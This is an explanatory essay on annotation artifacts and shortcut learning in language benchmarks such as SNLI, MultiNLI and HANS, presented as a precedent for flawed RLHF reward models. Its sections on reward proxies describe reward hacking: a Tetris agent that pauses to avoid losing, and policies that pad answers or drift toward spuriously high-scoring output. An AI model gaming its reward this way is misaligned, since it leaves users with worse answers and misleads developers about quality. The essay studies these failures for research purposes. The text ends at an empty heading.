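# Annotation artifacts and shortcut learning in NLP benchmarks as a precedent for flawed reward models

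## What are annotation artifacts and reward proxies, and why compare them?

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, gave his name to a common fault in tests of ability, in which the subject gets the right answers in a way the testers did not intend. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years teaching him with a counting frame and rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add, read, name the weekday of a date and pick the wrong note out of a chord. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched him over two days and signed a statement that they had found no trick. They were persuaded partly because Hans also answered other people correctly while von Osten was away.

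The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* how he found the explanation that autumn. He tested the horse on each kind of problem both with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% if no one had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

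The cue was tiny movements of the head. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the number they expected, which stopped him. They did not know they were doing it. Pfungst learned to make the movements on purpose and could then get Hans to tap any number without asking him a question.

So Hans had learned something real from being rewarded with carrots, since he could earn them by watching the questioner. The thirteen men had been impressed by the precaution of changing the questioner, but this left the cue in place because the new questioners also knew the answers and made the same movements. Only a trial that separated the cue from the correct answer could expose what the horse was doing. The commission had run five trials of roughly that sort. Hans did worse on them, mostly tapping back a number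 he had heard when he should have calculated with it. The commission's record gives a misunderstanding over the instructions as a possible excuse.

An *annotation artifact* is a pattern left by the way a dataset was made that predicts the label without being part of the task. A *reward proxy* is a measurable score that developers use in training in place of what they actually want. From 2018 on, researchers found artifacts in some of the best-known language benchmarks, and found that the usual tests had hidden them. Developers also build reward proxies for language models from human labels and check them on more human labels, so we may learn something about these proxies from what happened to the benchmarks.

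### Sentence pairs and shortcuts

Much of the benchmark story concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the dataset that made the task popular for training neural networks, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions. The instructions gave an example. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write:

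- "There are animals outdoors", which is definitely true (entailment);
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true (neutral);
- "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is definitely false (contradiction).

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and left the rest for training. Testing a model on unseen examples from the same source as its training data is standard practice. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It reveals when a model has merely memorized its training examples. SNLI also kept each photo caption in only one of the three parts, so remembering a premise from training would not help with the test.

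In a second check, four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs without seeing the author's choice, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. This gave good reason to believe the labels, but neither check covered how the workers wrote their sentences. Somebody who needs a false caption quickly may use "nobody" or "not", and the label is still correct because the caption is false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave such patterns their usual name in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and reported a classifier that labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. They stress that an artifact does not make any single example wrong. The problem is how sentences are distributed across the labels.

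A model that relies on such a pattern has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts and defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved elsewhere.

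No i.i.d. test could have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on i.i.d. pictures. Such a test detects overfitting, where a rule fits only the training examples. Telling a shortcut from the intended rule requires *out-of-distribution* data, which differ systematically from the training data. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, so learning position was not an error in any ordinary sense. The expectation that the rule should be shape comes from people, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" is subjective. This subjectivity hardly matters for telling stars from moons, but it matters more when the task is to recognize a good answer to a question.

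Geirhos and colleagues also count exploiting loopholes in reward functions as shortcut learning. One of their examples is a program that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but instead learned to pause the game, which kept it from ever losing.

### Scores that people's choices teach

Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a reply for helpfulness and honesty, whereas a programmer can write at least a crude one for Tetris. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore learns the score, an approach the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have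 the reward model score the language model's responses and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which of them was preferred. The usual reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

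P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score the same, the formula gives 50%. If the first scores 2 points higher, it gives about 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 105 and 103, and a single score is not the probability that a response is good.

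Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The penalty is about 0.13 when the gap is 2 and about 2.13 when it is −2. The formula contains no term for the annotator's reasons, so rewarding any feature that tends to go with the preferred response will lower the penalty, whether or not that feature influenced the annotator's choice.

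To check a reward model, developers keep some preference pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. This measure is called held-out pairwise accuracy, and guessing would yield 50%. SNLI used the same procedure, in which models learn from human labels and are tested on more of the same labels. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the connection explicit by treating length, agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. A reward model that relies on these shortcuts can do well on familiar pairs and badly on others.

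Developers then train the model, called the policy, to score highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the policy's own starting point. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The penalty is large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce, and β sets the penalty's weight.

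Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of this stage of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier scores answers by checking them, for example on mathematics problems. The verifier is also a reward proxy in the broad sense, though it does not learn from preference pairs.

### What the dispute is about

Learned scores are imperfect, which becomes a worry when something optimizes them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The survey argues that a language model's high scores do reflect quality early in training, but that strong optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

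In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three responses to a prompt. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes quality with a spurious component, and the third response has so much of that component that it gets the highest reward. The reward still looks fine on the model's ordinary output, because it ranks the first response above the second and two random draws would include the third only about 4% of the time.

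Training now multiplies the odds between any two responses by e^(*d*/λ), where *d* is the difference in reward and λ has the same role as β above. Suppose the third response's reward is 0.1 higher than the first's. With λ at 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the odds of the third response against the first rise from roughly 1:25 to 6:1. If λ is lower still, the policy gives the third response almost every time. Average quality falls from about 0.74 toward 0.4 while the reward keeps rising.

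Real networks behave similarly. In a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the true reward as well as the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined.

If proxies fail where nobody has checked them, a sensible response is to keep the policy where somebody has. A proxy's *validated region* is the kinds of prompt and response on which people have checked it against human judgment. The KL penalty is a rough way to keep the policy inside that region. When the policy does move, developers can correct the proxy to keep up. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by reweighting the original training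 data to match what the current policy writes, which made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current output without any new labels. Developers could also pay for new labels. On this view, they can manage Goodhart's law by continually maintaining the proxy, though this may be expensive.

The reply works well against the third response in the example, which did damage because it was rare. But it depends on the exploitable errors lying outside the validated region, and some may not. Suppose annotators often chose the longer of two responses because it happened to be more complete, and the reward model learned to reward length itself. A policy could then add a paragraph of padding to every answer. No single answer would look odd, because the data were full of long answers, so the KL penalty might stay modest. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since annotators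 usually preferred the longer response in the held-out pairs too. Reweighting the old pairs would not obviously help if they carry the same pattern. New labels would help if they came from people comparing padded answers with concise ones, but not if padding impressed those people too.

This is why the language benchmarks make a useful test case. A model tested on SNLI was about as far inside a validated region as a model can be. The test sentences came from the same pool of workers as the training sentences, following the same instructions, and several people had confirmed each label. Even so, the test shared a flaw with the training data, so a high score did not show that a model had compared the two sentences in each pair.

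The comparison is limited by two differences. An NLI classifier has no control over the sentences it labels, but a policy writes the text that the reward model scores, so it can produce more and more of whatever raises the score. This could make a small artifact much more harmful. Readers also mostly agree on whether one sentence contradicts another, so researchers can build a test in which the cue predicts the wrong answer. The right answer is harder to determine when judging helpfulness.

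SNLI came out in 2015 and the result from hypotheses alone in 2018, so the flaw was in a widely used benchmark for about three years. But finding it took only an off-the-shelf text classifier and hiding the premise.

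## How could a classifier label sentence pairs after reading only one sentence?

A hypothesis on its own should give no clue to its label. "A man is asleep" follows from some premises, contradicts others and is merely possible given the rest. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so the three labels are about equally common, and always guessing the same label would be right about a third of the time. A classifier can do better without the premise only if people write differently for different labels.

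The same risk applied to SNLI's successor, MultiNLI, because workers again wrote one hypothesis for each label, whatever kind of text the premise came from. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* because SNLI's captions covered only simple visual scenes. They took premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations, and collected about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar text.

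### How habits get into the sentences

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an SNLI caption: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker wrote three hypotheses for it:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment);
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral);
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

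The first hypothesis stays safely true by leaving out the sticks, the conversation and everyone's sex. The second adds a plausible motive that the caption does not mention. The third denies part of the caption. Each is a sensible answer to the instructions, but when workers use these strategies on thousands of captions, vague words become common in the entailments, statements of purpose in the neutral sentences, and negations in the contradictions.

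The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. In SNLI's example about the two dogs, the entailment ("There are animals outdoors") drops the number and replaces "dogs" with a more general word. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both strong signs of entailment across the dataset. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses were a sign of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, though they had no comparison group that worked without it. Priming cannot explain every habit, because the example's contradiction, about pets on a couch, contains no negation, yet negation was one of the best signs of contradiction.

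### Hiding the premise

A *partial-input baseline* is a model given only part of the input to test how well the label can be predicted without the rest. The NLI version is called hypothesis-only. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words and otherwise ignores word order. They compared it with a majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

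| Test set | fastText, hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Two other hypothesis-only classifiers gave similar results, so the finding did not depend on fastText. The small drop from matched to mismatched suggests that most of the cues had little to do with genre.

For comparison, the best simple classifier that Bowman and colleagues published with SNLI in 2015 used both sentences and scored 78.2%. fastText, reading only the hypothesis, achieved about three quarters of that classifier's gain over the majority baseline. This does not prove that a model given both sentences relies on the same cues in the hypothesis, although the stronger models that Gururangan and colleagues re-tested did much worse on the examples fastText got wrong.

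### Which words give the label away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or "class", in the training data:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when the two are equal, positive when the word and the label occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

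In an invented dataset of 30 hypotheses, ten for each label, the word "not" appears in eight, six of which are contradictions. The word and the label occur together in 6/30 of the hypotheses, or 0.2. If they were unrelated, we would expect 8/30 × 10/30, or about 0.089. The ratio of the observed share to the expected one is 2.25, and its natural logarithm is 0.81.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 1 to each count |
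|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| man | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

"Nobody" gets the highest raw score from a single sentence, which could easily be chance. The last column shows the usual fix, called smoothing, which adds a constant to every count and keeps each label's overall share at a third. Gururangan and colleagues added 100. With that much smoothing, a word that occurs only once scores less than 0.01 for any label, and a word needs many occurrences, mostly under one label, to come near the top.

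The top-ranked words fit the tricks in the bamboo example. For entailments, they include general words such as "animal" and "instrument", and approximate ones such as "some" and "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they include "because", adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", and superlatives such as "favorite", all of which add something the premise leaves open. For contradictions, they include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also include "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

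No single word accounts for much of the 67%, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. The classifier had to combine many cues, including phrases. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier given only such predictive phrases, of up to three words, scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText's score. With only predictive single words, it scored 60.2%.

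The length of the hypothesis is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly words), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments simply by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are so varied.

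### Ten datasets

The pattern extends beyond SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that was competitive on SNLI when it had both sentences. With only the hypothesis, the network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only | Majority baseline | Margin (points) |
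|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 35 |
| MultiNLI, matched | workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | workers wrote one for each label | 55.2% | 35.2% | 20 |
| SPR | templates, from another task's labels | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21 |
| SciTail | science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 7 |
| JOCI | generated automatically, then labelled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5 |
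| FN+ | premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% | 4 |

The MultiNLI figures are for its development sets, because the test labels were not public. On the other four datasets (DPR, ADD-1, SICK and MPE) the network matched the majority baseline exactly.

Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking the way a dataset was built to the size of the problem. Asking people to write a sentence for a given label may be the riskiest method, since SNLI has by far the largest margin, but automatic methods can leave artifacts too. Many of the non-entailments in FN+, which tests paraphrases, were made by swapping in a word that did not fit, which could turn "the way the system works" into "the way the system creations". Bad grammar therefore became a sign of non-entailment. When Poliak and colleagues checked 200 FN+ hypotheses by hand, 88% of the 50 that the network had correctly labelled as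 entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

On SPR, however, the network's high score, which beat the best published result of 80.6%, partly reflects real knowledge about the world. The hypotheses in SPR are about properties of things in a sentence, such as whether they were sentient. The network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign, which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do without the premise. A partial-input baseline shows how much of the label is predictable from one part of the input, but someone still has to look at the examples to find out whether an artifact is responsible.

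### The earlier warnings

A dataset can also contain artifacts when a hypothesis-only classifier merely matches the majority baseline, as SICK shows. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, separately tested the parts of their entry for a competition on SICK. One part checked only whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". A classifier using only that check identified about 86% of the contradictions, compared with 77% for their full system, but none of the entailments. SICK therefore had a strong artifact that the hypothesis-only network did not detect four years later.

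Bowman and colleagues knew that SICK had spurious patterns and blamed them on its partly automatic construction. They presented SNLI's entirely human-written sentences as a strength.

The main NLI tests before SNLI were the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, and they had shown an even earlier sign of trouble. In 2009, a simple model that compared the words in the two sentences, ignoring their order, scored 63% on the third challenge, better than more than half of the competing teams. The model used both sentences, so its result revealed nothing about hypotheses alone, but it showed that a respectable score required very little analysis of language.

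The closest precedent came from the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The same person wrote the right and wrong endings for each story, so that differences between writers would not help, and nine baselines did little better than chance. Then Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the style of the endings. It scored 72.4% without seeing any of the story, only 2.3 points below the best existing system, when guessing would give 50%. Using the same writer for both endings had not removed the differences in style, because people used fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates" when they were writing a wrong ending.

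Cai, Tu and Gimpel found much the same at about the same time in *Pay Attention to the Ending*. Their system scored 74.7% with the stories and 72.5% with only the endings. They estimated that humans could reach 78% from the endings alone.

Williams and colleagues nearly found the problem in MultiNLI themselves. In a table of linguistic features, they reported that 48% of development pairs containing negation were contradictions, and they suggested that their models might be using negation to predict the label. But they described such pairs as only "slightly more likely" to be contradictions, and they did not test a model on the hypothesis alone.

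### Why deleting the easy examples does not work

Gururangan and colleagues considered removing the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, but they saw two problems with this remedy.

Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. Deleting the 80 contradictions removes the old artifact but creates a new one, because "no" now appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses. A classifier can use the word to rule out contradiction just as easily as it used it to predict contradiction before.

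Deleting examples also removes things a model ought to learn. "Animal" is a cue for entailment partly because a dog really is an animal, and a model trained without such pairs would learn less about meaning. Gururangan and colleagues instead suggest balancing the cues across the labels, changing the instructions, or having a program flag overused tricks while workers are still writing.

Liu and colleagues deleted more broadly, removing every training example that contained even one telltale phrase. This should not reverse a cue in the same way, because it also removes examples where the cue is wrong. When they counted a phrase as telltale if it went with one label more than 50% of the time, only 4% of SNLI's training examples were left. With a 70% threshold, 43.8% were left. They trained one network on that 43.8% and another on a random sample of the same size, then compared accuracy on test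 examples where the phrases pointed to the right label with accuracy on those where they pointed to the wrong one. The gap was still about 25 points after the deletion, compared with 41 points for the random sample. Overall accuracy was slightly lower after the deletion, at 80.9% against 82.8%.

### Sentences written by language models

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write training data. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three 2023 models SNLI's original instructions and had each write new hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for labelling text.

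| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models repeated phrases far more than the workers did. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Some of the giveaway words came from the example in the instructions. "Outdoors" was a sign of entailment for all three models, and "couch" was a sign of contradiction for Mistral. This fits the suspicion that the example had primed the human workers too, although this experiment also had no version without the example.

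Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so bad labelling by GPT-4 was not the problem. GPT-4's hypotheses also shared some patterns with those written by people. A classifier trained only on the crowd workers' hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of new hypotheses from the workers.

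## Did the trained models rely on these artifacts?

A model given both sentences doesn't have to rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier uses, because it has better evidence. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaway cues. A student who can't see the context has to use the cues, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

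Most of the models that researchers tested between 2018 and 2022 relied on shortcuts to some extent. The extent varied between shortcuts, and even between copies of one model trained on the same data. All of these models are much weaker than the language models of 2026.

### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the ordinary training data, with both premise and hypothesis, and scored them on each part.

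| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN was the strongest of the three. The hard examples make up a third of SNLI's test set, but they account for about two thirds of DIIN's errors. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts in the hypothesis.

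The gap fits that conclusion but does not establish it. A model that used only fastText's cues would score far below 72.7% on the hard examples, since fastText gets all of them wrong by definition. The hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. "Nobody is outside" plainly contradicts a caption about a crowd in a park, so a careful reader would find that example easy too. Hypotheses without such wording may more often be borderline.

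### Cues that need both sentences

An example can be "hard" in this sense and still have a shortcut, if the shortcut needs information from both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) by planting artifacts in SNLI. In their first version, they made three copies of each example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels. But a premise-only model would easily learn to read the label from the premise.

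Their second version hides the label from both baselines. They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination gives the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
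| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column contains every label once, so either code word alone leaves all three labels possible. A model that sees both words can memorize the nine combinations and score 100% without reading any English. If the dataset consisted only of the code words, both partial-input baselines would score at chance and the dataset would seem free of artifacts.

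Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so one extra word solved about 15% of the examples the model had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera. The model answered entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly switched to contradiction when given the word "camera". The most similar training examples were also about children and cameras.

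Feng and colleagues count the extra noun as an artifact because it looks useless to a person. This is debatable. People tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" is some evidence, though weak, that the boy is not crying. But the model got these examples right without most of the premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found much clearer evidence of a shortcut that uses both sentences. They suspected that NLI models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. They tested this rule and two narrower versions of it:

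- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

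Models could learn these rules from MultiNLI's training data, where far more examples fit them than contradict them. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. For the narrower rules, the counts were 1,274 against 72 and 1,004 against 58. Of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and keep the overlap rule.

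Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The rules give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. Almost any noun in the vocabulary makes sense with almost any verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

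McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS it scored as follows:

| Rule | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% are stronger evidence that BERT relied on the rules than scores near 50% would have been, because a model that answered at random would get about half the examples right. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, BERT got none of the examples right. Three older kinds of model mostly did even worse. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for a new run of ordinarily trained BERT models, which scored about 10%, 1% and 5% where the rules are wrong.

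People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they do not make the same mistakes as the models. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts HANS tests for.

BERT probably did not lack the necessary grammar either. Earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires identifying the subject. McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built from the same templates as HANS, and it then scored close to 100% on every part of the test. BERT could therefore learn the distinctions, but little in MultiNLI had required it to.

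BERT also learned a new shortcut from the extra examples. In one run, McCoy and colleagues included passive premises with hypotheses that were not entailed, but none with hypotheses that were. Before the retraining, BERT had classified all the examples of the omitted kind correctly, accepting, for instance, that "the authors were supported by the tourists" entails "the tourists supported the authors." Afterward it got all of them wrong, possibly because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

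HANS provides strong evidence that BERT had learned a bad rule, but little evidence of how much that rule contributed to BERT's 84% accuracy. McCoy and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise.

### Same training data, different rules

A single BERT model's result might have been due to chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but their scores on the HANS examples with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

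Neither the training data nor the benchmark score determined which rule a model learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies of the model used sentence structure, while the others used something close to a list of the words.

Better models relied less on word overlap. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same design but learned from about ten times as much text. The larger RoBERTa model scored 77.1% on HANS overall, compared with 62.5% for the smaller BERT model. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%.

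To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues removed training examples that contradicted the shortcut. They ranked MultiNLI's non-entailment pairs by how many of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, and deleted those with the most overlap first. After they had deleted about 6.4% of the training data, most of the models scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Pretraining on more text helped the models learn more from a few exceptions to the shortcut, but did not by itself teach them to avoid it.

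The models also needed time to learn from those exceptions. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who ended training when the benchmark score levelled off would have got a model that relied more on the shortcut than one trained for longer.

The progress did not extend to every task. Tu and colleagues also trained the models to recognize paraphrases, using pairs of questions from Quora. Two questions with the same words are usually paraphrases, but "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" does not mean the same as "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" On a test set full of such reversals, the larger RoBERTa scored 39.5%, worse than guessing. Only 247 of the roughly 364,000 training pairs had the same words but different meanings, and the test sentences were longer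 and more complicated than those in HANS. Tu and colleagues think the models needed more exceptions to learn from.

### An argument task

Word overlap probably explained little of BERT's score on MultiNLI, but on a task about arguments, a shortcut seems to have explained nearly all of it. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each example gives a claim and a reason for it, and asks which of two further statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. For example:

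- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
- **Correct warrant:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Wrong warrant:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, only three points below the average for people untrained in the task. This was suspicious because BERT had only 1,210 training examples, and the answers often depend on world knowledge that the examples do not supply.

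Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a strong cue. In 64% of the examples it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and in those cases that warrant was correct 61% of the time. They also found other, weaker cues. BERT scored up to 71% when given only the warrants, without the claim or the reason.

They then tested whether BERT used such cues when given the whole argument. They added a second copy of each test example with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became correct. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Cues in the warrants alone can't help on this test set, because each warrant is correct in one copy and incorrect in the other. A model that chooses the same warrant both times gets exactly one of the two right.

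BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50% on the new test, with a best run of 53%. Most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset, so they were not especially strange. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes its performance on this task, but the training set was tiny, so the result does not show that BERT would learn nothing from hundreds of thousands of NLI examples.

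### Changing the premise

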